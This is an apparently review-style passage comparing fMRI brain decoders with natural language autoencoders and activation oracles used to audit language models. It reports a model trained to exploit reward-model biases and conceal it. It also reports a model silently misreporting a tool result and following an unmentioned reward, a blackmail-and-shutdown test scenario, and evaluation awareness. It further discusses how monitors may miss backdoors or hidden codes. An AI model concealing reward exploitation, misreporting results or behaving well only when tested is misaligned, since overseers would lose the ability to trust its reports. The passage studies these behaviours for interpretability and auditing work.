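Anthropic has released NLAs for several openly available models, including Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, so others can now test the method. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies the same method to Qwen3-8B. According to *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an NLA also works on lightly retrained versions of its target model, with little loss of FVE.

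### The resemblance to the fMRI decoder

The reconstructor does much the same job as the encoding model in the Texas fMRI decoder. Each predicts the activity that should accompany a given text, and a program then compares the prediction with the recorded activity.

| | Texas fMRI decoder | Natural language autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| What proposes the text | GPT-1, without using the scan | The verbalizer, which receives the activation |
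| What predicts activity from the text | The encoding model | The reconstructor |
| What keeps the text fluent | GPT-1's choice of likely words | Training on summaries, and the penalty for drifting |
| When the match affects the text | During decoding, to choose between candidates | Only during training |

The fMRI decoder checks its candidates against each new scan, whereas a trained NLA's verbalizer writes its description in one go, without checking it against the activation. A description that matches the activation poorly is kept unless researchers test it with the reconstructor and discard it.

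The two systems also differ in what keeps the text to its ordinary meaning. The fMRI decoder's encoding model was trained on stories that people had heard and then stayed fixed, so GPT-1 could not develop a private code with it. An NLA's reconstructor is trained on text the verbalizer writes, so those two models could develop one. Only the initial summaries and the penalty for drifting keep them to ordinary English. This is why NLAs needed the paraphrasing test, which would make little sense for the fMRI decoder.

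### Replies in the wrong language

Anthropic used NLAs when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English messages in other languages, such as Russian or Arabic. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The NLA descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply began, and even before the word "vodka". When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

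They then examined five conversations, each of which had switched to a different language. The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual reply early and continued to do so, but almost never mentioned other foreign languages. The verbalizer was therefore unlikely to be mentioning foreign languages at random.

The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a non-native English speaker. The researchers suspected that this came from faulty training examples in which someone had translated the user's message into English but left the reply in the original language. A model trained on such examples would learn to look for faint signs of a user's native language and reply in it. When the researchers searched the training data, they found such examples.

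The discovery supports the explanation well, because the faulty examples exist whether or not the NLA's descriptions were accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not report retraining the model without those examples, which would have been the most direct test of the cause. An engineer might also have suspected bad data from the replies alone, but the NLA's descriptions gave a specific idea of what to look for. An activation oracle would have been less helpful, since nobody had a reason to ask it whether the user was Russian, and the question itself could have prompted a "yes".

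### The misreported tool result

In another test, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that runs code. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 told the user 491 and did not mention that the tool disagreed, even though its instructions were to report results accurately.

The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool, and later used that answer in place of the tool's. They mentioned deception and an incorrect answer only at the token where the model misreported the result. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the conflict as it answered and had not planned to deceive anyone.

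They checked this account with an attribution graph, a diagram that estimates how strongly each feature in a model contributed to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model was reading the problem, before it used the tool. A feature for numbers ending in 92 was active on the tool's result. Both influenced the final answer, but the earlier calculation influenced it more.

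The graph therefore confirms where 491 came from without relying on the verbalizer's words. It provides much less support for the conclusion about deception, which relies on the earlier descriptions not mentioning deception. A verbalizer that writes only a few snippets about each activation can easily leave something out.

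## Do descriptions of AI internal states pass the same tests?

Most of the checks that exposed weak brain decoders also work on verbalizers. They are often easier to run, because researchers have the full text that produced each activation and can repeat a test thousands of times without volunteer fatigue.

### Taking the activation away

The first EEG-to-text decoders did as well with random numbers as with EEG, but verbalizers do better on this check. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) describes UAV, a system that answers questions about a short text from a single activation. The paper compares UAV with versions that received no activation or meaningless numbers, and with a version trained on activations paired with the wrong texts. Training on the questions alone improved answers on classification tasks, but the version with the correct activations was best at recovering specific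 facts and summarising the text.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, ran a stricter check on natural language autoencoders (NLAs), similar to swapping brain recordings within a passage. They paired texts that share a subject but differ in one important respect, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". A language model then answered a question about one text, using either that text's NLA description or its partner's. After a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning, the correct description typically made the right answer 3 to 11 times as probable as the partner's description. If the NLAs had captured only the shared subject, the two descriptions would have been equally useful.

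So verbalizers do use the activation, but they may extract only information that was already in the input text. A brain decoder that recovers a patient's words is valuable because there is no other way to get them. Researchers studying an AI model already have its input, so they want privileged information, meaning information available from the model's internal state but not from its input or output.

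In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested whether earlier evaluations had required privileged information. (This is a different team from the Li and colleagues who trained models to explain their own computations.) The test used six kinds of question, such as which currency a country uses or which sport an athlete plays. The verbalizers received activations from a text that named the country or athlete, while an ordinary copy of the same model received only the text and the question. The table shows the average share of correct answers.

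| What answered the question | Llama 3 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalizer trained with Pan and colleagues' method | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes, without training | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Ordinary model with only the text | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Access to activations gave no advantage. Patchscopes did worst, even though lenient scoring again favoured it. The verbalizers must have used the activations, because they never received the text. But a verbalizer could have found the word "Japan" in an activation and supplied "yen" from its own knowledge, so these questions cannot show whether it found anything the target model had added.

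The researchers then tested whether activations contain enough of the text for this to work. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million web passages to recover a text from its activations. An ordinary copy of Llama 3 then answered the questions from the recovered text alone. When the recovery model had every token's activations, the answers were right 64% of the time on average, the same as the trained verbalizer's. With only one token's activation, the recovered text was less accurate, and the best version averaged about 30%, compared with 38% for Patchscopes.

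Researchers call this explanation text inversion. The experiment shows only that a verbalizer could work this way. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a result that text inversion cannot explain. The study used three copies of one model, each trained to hint at a different secret word without saying it. All three copies received the same text, yet a verbalizer trained only on the original model gave three different answers. It must have detected something that the extra training had changed.

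### Whose knowledge is it?

Li and colleagues also tested a case where the target model and the verbalizer had learned different facts. They invented people, gave each one a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music, and trained a target model on biographies of these people. The verbalizer had not learned these facts, so it could get them right only by reading them from the activations or by chance.

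The researchers made three versions of the data. In the first, a person's details fitted the stereotypes suggested by their name. The trained verbalizer identified 72% of the countries, but an ordinary model given only the name and the question identified 36%, so stereotypes could account for much of the score. In the second version, the researchers shuffled the details among the people, and the verbalizer's accuracy on countries fell to 3%. Its answers matched the original details better than the shuffled ones the target model had learned. In the third, both the people and their details were imaginary, and the verbalizer and Patchscopes both scored zero on every question.

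The third version is an unusually hard test, because a verbalizer would have to name a country it had never encountered. The shuffled version is fairer, since its answers were real countries and foods. The trained verbalizer still got no more than 8% right on any question in that version.

The reverse experiment gave the verbalizer knowledge that the target model lacked. A verbalizer that reported only what the target model knew should have scored zero, but the trained verbalizer averaged 27% and Patchscopes 37%. Both scores were slightly higher than in a comparable test where the target model had learned the facts (24% and 35%). The scores include lucky guesses, because each question had at most ten possible answers and Patchscopes could make many attempts. Still, they show no sign that the target model's knowledge helped.

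Karvonen and colleagues, who developed activation oracles, ran an adapted version of the test with more encouraging results. They trained each oracle on the original model, then gave it activations from a copy that had learned about the invented people. For openly available models, accuracy rose from about 5% without oracle training to 14% with full training. For Claude Haiku 3.5, accuracy was 35%, but the amount of oracle training made no clear difference. The oracles also did better than Patchscopes, so they apparently recovered some knowledge stored in the model but absent from the text, though they still got most answers wrong.

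### Do the descriptions help an investigator?

The strongest defence of verbalizers is that they have helped in audits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to misbehave. The model was first trained on invented documents about a supposed Oxford study of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. According to the documents, reward models have 52 strange preferences, such as one for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit many of these preferences and hide that it was doing so.

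An AI agent then had to find the root cause. With an NLA and the ability to talk to the model, it could succeed without access to the training data. Earlier tools had not reliably made this possible. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and found NLA descriptions that attributed it to known reward-model biases.

The NLA started as a copy of the misbehaving model, so its verbalizer had been trained on the same invented documents. When it received an activation about chocolate, it might have recalled those documents from its own training, much as Li and colleagues' verbalizers relied on their own knowledge. In that case, its description would still help an auditor discover what the model had learned, but it would be weaker evidence that the model was using that knowledge when it wrote the recipe.

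Verbalizers have been less useful for behaviour that nobody planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), a team that includes developers of both oracles and NLAs, searched for surprising behaviour, mostly in real conversations. In one case, the names of a piece of code's inputs misled Gemma-3-27B into claiming that the code returned numbers from 2 to 9, when the true range was 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses when the inputs were called "max" and "min", but in 1 of 30 when they were called "a" and "b".

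The researchers asked AI agents to predict whether edits like this would change the behaviour. Some agents had only the conversation, while others could also use an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder. None of the tools improved the predictions, and this held for agents using models from three companies. Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve how the agents used the tools, but it did not succeed.

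The tools affected the agents' answers, but helpful and misleading clues cancelled out. NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the thing the edit changed and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. The agents could also often infer the cause from the conversation itself. The result suggests that success with deliberately altered models may not carry over to ordinary ones, but it does not show that the descriptions were wrong.

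### Starting from false descriptions

An NLA first learns to write by imitating Claude's guesses about what the target model might be computing. If training the NLA to rebuild activations also made its descriptions accurate, that training should correct errors it learned from imitation. In 2026, researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B by asking Claude for false descriptions related to the text. For an advertisement about a Latin American textile workshop, Claude wrote that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages.

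They trained one NLA from these false descriptions and another from ordinary ones. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the claims each NLA made about 1,000 new texts. The researchers call a claim "plausible" if it is true of the text, since nobody knows whether it is true of the model's computation.

| | Ordinary start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after imitation | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
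| Plausible claims after imitation | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs ended up with almost the same fraction of variance explained (FVE), so judging by FVE alone would have made them seem about equally good. Yet over 99% of the second NLA's claims were implausible. Reinforcement learning barely corrected its false start and made the ordinary NLA less accurate.

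Training did remove some kinds of unwanted text. In another experiment, Claude ended every description with a statement that Carthage must be destroyed. The sentence disappeared within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, because descriptions have a length limit and a sentence that never changes cannot help to identify an activation. When Claude instead expressed a love of Carthage throughout its descriptions, the share that mentioned the city fell to 0.6% within 200 steps. Training therefore seems to remove useless words quickly, but it can leave false ones that help with reconstruction.

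The researchers offer two explanations for the high FVE. One is that a few true details account for most of it. Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly even when told to write falsehoods, and the part of a description about the last token matters most for rebuilding the activation. An NLA trained only on that part reached an FVE of 0.67. The other explanation is that the false claims varied consistently with the text. For instance, if descriptions of Latin American crafts always mentioned Portugal, the reconstructor could learn to associate "Portugal" with Latin America.

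Some independent evidence shows that such codes can form. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) trained small NLAs on artificial stories in which every fact was known. In all five ordinary training runs, the reconstructor came to rely on some false wording. A second reconstructor, trained separately, could make little use of that wording but could still use the true claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tests with paraphrases and translations could miss a code made of false facts, because a false claim keeps its meaning when it is paraphrased or translated.

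The false-start experiment used one fairly small model and 20,000 documents, a fifth of the usual number. Even the ordinary NLA was much less accurate than Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6, so a larger model with more data might correct more of the errors. However, Lek and colleagues found that false or unsupported claims became more common as FVE rose in three models, including Qwen2.5-7B. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat for the Claude models.

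### Checking one claim at a time

The more specific an NLA's claims are, the less often they are right. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split the Opus 4.6 NLA's descriptions into separate claims and check them against the text. Claims about themes were right 64% of the time, claims about named entities 28%, and claims about details, such as supposed quotations, 24%.

The NLA's errors were usually related to the text. For a passage on Korean history, it named a specific historical source that was not in the passage. The Texas fMRI decoder made the same kind of mistake. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise reading NLA descriptions for their themes.

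They also recommend looking for repetition. When they ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text, claims that appeared at several positions were more likely to be true. But some words recur for other reasons. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* tested whether an NLA could identify a hidden word that each model had learned. For one base model, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of models whose hidden word was something else, so an NLA would often seem to identify "book" correctly just by chance. Repetition, like a brain decoder's score, therefore has to be compared with a chance level.

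Repetition also helps with activation oracles. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, an oracle named a model's secret word correctly 46.6% of the time. When the researchers had it answer ten times and accepted an answer only if at least eight attempts agreed, the accepted answers were right 94.3% of the time. However, only 19.4% of cases produced an accepted answer, so the rule discarded about 60% of the answers the oracle would have got right. This method filters out random guesses, but not mistakes the oracle makes every time.

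Results are worse for the NLAs that Anthropic has released for openly available models than for Opus 4.6. Lek and colleagues used another language model to check these NLAs' claims and found that the text contradicted or did not support between 76% and 93% of them. One text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but an NLA trained by Lek's team produced three other names, including Kristopher Ellis.

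Some of the unsupported claims may be true of the model. The claim about a teenager in the driving-licence example would count as unsupported even if the target model had inferred a teenager. This possibility doesn't excuse contradicted claims, such as the singer's invented names.

The same descriptions can still be useful for identifying a text. When a language model used the released NLAs' descriptions to pick the correct continuation of each text from ten options, it was right at least 96% of the time. A description with the right subject and style can rule out the other nine options even if most of its details are wrong, just as Horikawa's descriptions could identify a video without getting every event right.

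*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that this follows from how NLAs are trained, because the reconstruction score measures only whether a description is enough to identify an activation, not whether the description is true.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* tested the difference between identifying an activation and describing it truthfully. The judge was the reconstructor, which, unlike any human, can compare a description directly with the real activation. It picked the right description over descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one claim made false, it picked the original only 60.2% of the time, which is compatible with guessing given 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points.

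The test relied on the NLA's original description being true. Since many NLA claims are false, some of the edits probably replaced one false claim with another, and neither claim should have helped the reconstructor more than the other. The result therefore partly reflects how inaccurate the original descriptions were.

Dingeto ran a larger test of the same kind on the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. For each of 1,517 specific claims, a program changed that claim alone and measured whether the rebuilt activation got worse. It clearly did for only about 2%. This is a lower limit on the share of claims that reflect the activation, because the method also missed many claims about topics that the activation was known to contain. Simple classifiers could recover the gist of a text from an activation about three times as accurately as specific facts. Many of the details may therefore not have been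 in the activations for the verbalizer to find.

### Describing a different model

Brain decoders usually fail on a new person, and verbalizers can fail just as badly on a new model. Li and colleagues trained a verbalizer based on Ministral to read activations from Llama 3, then compared it with one based on Llama 3.

| Question | Verbalizer based on Llama 3 | Verbalizer based on Ministral |
|---|---|---|
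| A country's currency | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| A food's country of origin | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| An athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| An athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| The company behind a product | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| A star's constellation | 0.41 | 0.08 |

Unlike a decoder applied to a new subject, the Ministral verbalizer had already been trained on Llama 3's activations. But the two models belong to different families, and this amount of training did not overcome the mismatch between their activations.

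To avoid this problem, UAV puts an adapter, a small trainable network, between the target model and the verbalizer. The adapter turns an activation into a series of inputs that the verbalizer can process like words. Training first adjusts only the adapter, to help the verbalizer reproduce the original text. It then adjusts the adapter and verbalizer together to answer questions.

A verbalizer based on Qwen3-4B scored 0.369 on activations from the larger Llama 3.1, almost as high as a verbalizer based on Llama 3.1 itself (0.379). These scores use a version of BERTScore on which Patchscopes scored below zero. The Qwen verbalizer also scored between 0.354 and 0.377 on activations from Gemma and Yi models. When the developers reused a verbalizer trained on one model and trained only a new adapter for another, it lost a little accuracy but remained far better than methods that use no training.

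The adapter resembles functional alignment between two people's brains, which also requires data from the new subject. Data is much easier to obtain from an AI model, and the developers used 469,000 texts for the first stage of training. But each target model and each layer needs its own adapter, and the developers tested only texts of up to 64 tokens. UAV still struggled with specific facts. The questions were also about the input text, so UAV's success does not show that one model can recover another's privileged information.

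Verbalizers transfer more easily between copies of the same model. The verbalizer in the experiment with three secret words had never been trained on the copies. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that Claude NLAs also seem to transfer well between versions, though they did not study this carefully. An auditor may therefore not need a new verbalizer each time a company slightly retrains its model.

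### Attempts to make verbalizers more truthful

One approach, described in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, is to train oracles on questions meant to be unanswerable by text inversion. Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a target model's written reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the words of the first. The oracle received activations from the first part only, so it had to find signs of where the reasoning was going. The resulting oracles gave more specific answers and, with further changes to the training, invented fewer details, but they still invented details often.

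Lek and colleagues changed what an NLA is rewarded for. An ordinary reconstructor has to make a single guess at the activation, and a useful description may not improve that guess. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" rules out two directions, but left and right average to zero, so the reconstructor's best guess is the same as it would be without the description.

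In their alternative, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also receives a copy of the activation blurred with random noise. If the blurred copy could point either right or up, the reconstructor can use the word "horizontal" to choose between them, so the word earns a reward. The researchers hoped that rewarding more of the true information would reduce the incentive to add false details.

Compared with ordinary NLAs the team trained itself, the share of unsupported or contradicted claims fell from 84% to 72% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 78% to 61% for Gemma-3-12B and from 81% to 73% for Apertus. The descriptions remained about as useful for identifying texts and had fewer writing faults. But most claims were still unsupported or contradicted because the new reward, like the old one, doesn't check them against the text.

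Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, instead separated reading the activation from answering questions about it. Their system, AVPO, works in two steps:

1. A model called an inverter reconstructs the original text from an activation, without knowing what anyone will ask.
2. A separate model answers the question from the reconstructed text alone.

A person can read the reconstruction and see whether a wrong answer came from the first step or the second. The researchers generated eight reconstructions of each text and scored them on whether they preserved its gist, details, and names and numbers. They then trained the inverter to favor high-scoring reconstructions over low-scoring ones. For activations from Llama 3.1, its answers scored up to 0.62 out of 1, compared with 0.49 for the best earlier method, UAV.

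AVPO's most striking improvement was on a test that used one-sentence summaries of medical notes. It invented a patient's name in 10% of cases, compared with 87% to 99% for earlier verbalizers. But it mostly left names out, and it gave the right one only 3% of the time, while the best earlier verbalizer did so 9% of the time. Earlier verbalizers almost always identified the patient's sex correctly, but AVPO did so 70% of the time, no better than a model given no information about the patient. Many of its reconstructions were also repetitive.

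AVPO relies entirely on text inversion. This makes its output easier to check, but its training rewards only information that was in the input. It could be useful to someone who has an activation but not the text that produced it. An auditor who already has the conversation and wants to know what the model concluded from it would learn much less.

Dingeto changes the target model so that its activations are easier to read. During training, the model is penalised when simple classifiers fail to recover chosen facts from its activations. New NLAs then described the chosen facts in the artificial stories almost perfectly, and the private codes disappeared. In Pythia-160M, a very small language model, a verbalizer described the chosen content correctly about 45% of the time, but almost never without the change.

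This training also lets researchers check a verbalizer without relying on its reconstructor. Dingeto had a program edit false descriptions until the reconstructor largely stopped penalising them. A new classifier that read the activation directly still ranked true claims above false ones 95% of the time, compared with 51% for a model without this training. But developers would have to choose in advance which facts to keep readable, so the method would not reveal problems that nobody had thought to look for.

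## What changes when the thing being read is a model and not a brain?

Dingeto's experiment has no counterpart in neuroscience, because nobody can retrain a person's brain to make it easier to read. Researchers can also copy a model, run it on the same text as often as they like, and alter its activations during a run. This control removes some of the problems of brain decoding, but new ones arise.

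### What counts as success

The Texas decoder was a success because it recovered the gist of what a person had heard. An auditor who already has an AI model's conversation would count a decoder as successful only if it recovered information from the model's internal states that the auditor couldn't get from the conversation.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* analyzes where access to activations could give an auditor an advantage. For example, the transcript shows whether the user asked about trademark law, but it may not show whether the model chose its answer before writing out its reasoning. Reading activations as well as the transcript can therefore improve an auditor's judgement about when the model chose its answer, but not about what the user asked. An auditor with only an activation might do worse than one with only the transcript, because an activation need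 not preserve every detail of the text.

A verbalizer's claims about the input text are the easiest to check but the least useful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably score well on all five tests they used to track their NLAs. These tests can still expose a bad verbalizer, since one that is often wrong about the text should not be trusted much on the model's plans. But a verbalizer's other claims could still be guesses even if it describes the text correctly.

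*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* illustrates this with an invented description, which says that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The part about vocabulary alone might be enough to reconstruct the activation. An auditor would care more about the decision, but the reconstruction might have been just as good if the verbalizer had written instead that the model was estimating the reader's social class.

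### Exact recordings, partial readings

Brain recordings are noisy, so researchers often average several of them, as Horikawa did. A model's activations need no averaging because researchers can copy every number exactly. If a verbalizer makes a mistake, either the activation did not contain the information or the verbalizer failed to report it; a poor recording can't be the cause.

Although all of a model's activations can be recorded, each of Anthropic's NLAs describes activations from only one layer, and the choice of layer can change the conclusion. In the audit of the Claude Haiku 3.5 model that exploited reward-model preferences, descriptions from an NLA for a layer just before the model's midpoint mentioned reward models. Descriptions from NLAs for a layer two-thirds of the way through did not, although they often mentioned particular preferences. An auditor who had tried only the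 later layer could have missed the connection between those preferences and reward models.

An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens. The verbalizer's output is also partly random, so the same activation can produce different descriptions.

Some information may be impossible to put into words. People cannot report most of what happens in their brains, and models may have a similar limit. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discuss Anthropic research that found a set of reportable states in a model's middle layers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. The model may be unable to name the trigger even when other tools can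 detect it, and an NLA might miss it too.

### Steering a model by editing its description

Researchers can test an explanation of a model by changing the internal state it describes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* reports an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their analysis suggested that the model identified Texas before it answered "Austin". When they replaced the feature for Texas with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento", as their explanation predicted.

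That experiment required a specially trained substitute model to find the features, and a great deal of work on a single prompt. An NLA offers a simpler way to specify a change, because the researcher can edit an English description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this with Claude Opus 4.6 and a rhyme whose first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally ended the second line with "rabbit", and the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit at the line break, before the model had written any of that line. They changed the rhyme as follows:

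1. They edited the description at the line break, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese".
2. The reconstructor turned both the original and the edited description into activations.
3. They subtracted the original description's activation from the edited one's. The difference, Δ, represents the change from rabbit to mouse.
4. They added this difference to the model's real activation, h, at the line break and let the model continue.

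The addition followed this formula, in which α sets the strength of the change:

new activation = h + α‖h‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖

Adding only the difference preserves information in the real activation that is missing from the description. With a large enough α, "rabbit" disappeared from the rhymes, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the method worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, including one that ended "a mouse in a house of a cat".

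The researchers also replaced the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description. This did not change Opus 4.6's rhyme, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Haiku 3.5 when they used an NLA for the layer where earlier research had located the plan. The weak results with Opus 4.6 may therefore come partly from editing the wrong layer.

The rhyme experiment has an alternative explanation, since adding a signal for "mouse" might make a model more likely to write "mouse" whether or not it had planned to write "rabbit". A second experiment avoids this problem because the edited words did not name the answer.

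A user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but a line of code in the model's instructions offered a reward for even ones. Adding that line changed the model's answers from always odd to almost always even, and the model never mentioned the reward. The NLA's descriptions included a reward for even numbers. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, calculated the difference as before, and added it at the last character of the line of code. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a change in a random direction, and it still always answered with a number.

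Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the NLA had captured a belief that influenced the model's choice. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* offers a weaker interpretation. The added signal may work like a new instruction that even numbers bring a penalty. The model would then respond to the edit as expected whether the original state was a belief, a copy of the instructions or a tendency to choose even numbers.

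The calculation allows this interpretation because the real activation affects the difference only through the words of the description. The edit therefore mainly tests whether the reconstructor can turn those words into a signal the model acts on. The difference between two descriptions on an unrelated subject would be a stronger comparison than a random signal, because it would show whether the words about reward mattered. The behaviour also changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

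### What brain stimulation can do

Electrical stimulation is the closest equivalent in people. Surgeons sometimes stimulate the brain of an awake patient to find areas they should not remove. If a small current stops the patient from naming pictures, the area is probably important for language. Stimulation can also make a muscle twitch or produce a simple sensation such as a flash of light. In the temporal lobe, it occasionally produces what seems to the patient like a memory.

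These effects show that activity in a region can cause a movement or an experience, but they are crude compared with changing a rhyme. A current affects many neurons with different roles near the electrode. It can interrupt a sentence, but nobody knows how to use it to replace one planned word with another.

The Texas encoding model can predict the fMRI response to a sentence about a mouse, much as an NLA's reconstructor predicts an activation. But no device can write the predicted pattern into a brain. The prediction would be too coarse anyway, because it gives the blood response of each small cube of tissue, not the firing of the neurons inside it.

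Researchers can also run a model from exactly the same state with and without an edit, whereas a patient who repeats a task may be tired or remember the earlier answer.

### Could the words be a private code?

Steering with edited descriptions depends on the reconstructor reading English roughly as a person does. If the reconstructor instead relied on a private code shared with the verbalizer, editing the English might not have the intended effect.

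Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such a code. Paraphrasing, shuffling and translating the descriptions lowered FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow as training continued. Cutting descriptions to two or three sentences or removing contradictions lowered FVE more, but those changes also removed ordinary information.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* reports a separate test on a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. A model that had not trained with the NLA paraphrased 60 descriptions, and the researcher measured how far each paraphrase moved the rebuilt activation, on a scale where 0% is no movement and 100% is the movement caused by swapping in the description of a different conversation. The median paraphrase moved it by 2.1%, and shuffling the words moved it by 15.2%.

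The paper concludes that any private convention must involve word order more than word choice. But shuffling also destroys ordinary meaning, so a reader of plain English would lose information too. The paraphrases are more informative. Most had little effect, but about one in 20 moved the activation by more than 25%, and reading the text did not reveal which ones would. The model that wrote the paraphrases was also a version of Qwen2.5-7B, so it may have shared some wording patterns with the NLA.

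Together, these tests make it unlikely that the NLAs tested use a code that people cannot read. They do not rule out a code made of readable but false statements, and the false-start experiment in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* suggests that such a code is possible.

### Checking a belief that nobody can observe

Researchers can tell a person what to think about in the scanner and ask afterwards whether they did it, but such reports aren't always reliable. In a 2005 experiment by Johansson and colleagues, people chose which of two photographed faces they found more attractive. The researchers sometimes secretly swapped the photographs, and many participants then explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected. The researchers could detect the error because they had recorded the original choice.

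Researchers can get a similar record by planting a secret in a model. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, NLAs recovered the secret word from most of the models that had learned one. But auditors also want to know about states that nobody planted, such as evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass a safety check and still cause harm later.

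Asking a model whether it knew it was being tested gives uncertain evidence. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute on two versions of Claude. When the institute asked after each interaction, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of the tests, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Yet Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested without being asked in only 2.3% of tests, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Counting only these unprompted mentions would have made the newer model seem less aware. But asking afterward could have led the model to work out something it had not considered during the test, and a deceptive model might not answer honestly.

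NLAs can describe a model's internal state without being given a question. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer named Kyle was going to shut it down and was having an affair. It did not blackmail him. Its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but an NLA description included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

Since nobody could check this description against the model's actual belief, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues varied how test-like the situation was and checked whether the NLA readings changed. For each transcript, they described the activations at 50 random tokens from the model's responses. They counted the transcript as "aware" if even one description referred to a test. They then made three comparisons:

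- **Tests and real use.** Readings were above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those the model never mentioned a test. Among 50 ordinary coding transcripts, the method flagged two, both of which were about designing evaluations.
- **Steering.** The researchers calculated the difference between activations from a prompt that said the model was being tested and those from a matched prompt. Adding this difference raised the readings on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered them.
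- **More realistic prompts.** Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests. A chemistry question with lettered options, for instance, became a message from someone who had just made a compound in a laboratory. Readings fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

The comparison with coding transcripts is imprecise because two out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%, so a reading slightly above 5% is weak evidence of awareness. The method can also miss awareness. In the blackmail test, NLA readings were lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned a test, probably because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long. Even descriptions of tokens right next to an open mention did not refer to a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend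 using the readings to compare situations rather than to estimate how strongly a model believes it is being tested.

A more basic objection, which *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* raises, is that anything that usually distinguishes tests from real use could produce the same pattern. The model might recognise the layout of an exam question without believing that anyone is testing it. The researchers' own scoring allows for this, because they counted the description "Consistent with swebench task format" as awareness. (SWE-bench is a set of programming problems.)

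Studies with other methods suggest that format matters a great deal. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites research on 37 openly available models in which the ability to detect tests depended largely on the format of the questions. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained simple classifiers on activations from Llama-3.1-8B. One was trained on benchmark questions and ordinary chats, as in earlier studies, and another on tests and real requests in both formats. The table shows how often each classified a prompt as a test.

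| Prompts | Usual training | Training with both formats |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational test items | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary user requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The classifier with the usual training had learned to recognise a format rather than a test. The better results in the last column don't prove that the model had a general representation of being tested, because all the conversational test items came from one collection of dialogues, and the classifier could have learned to recognise that collection.

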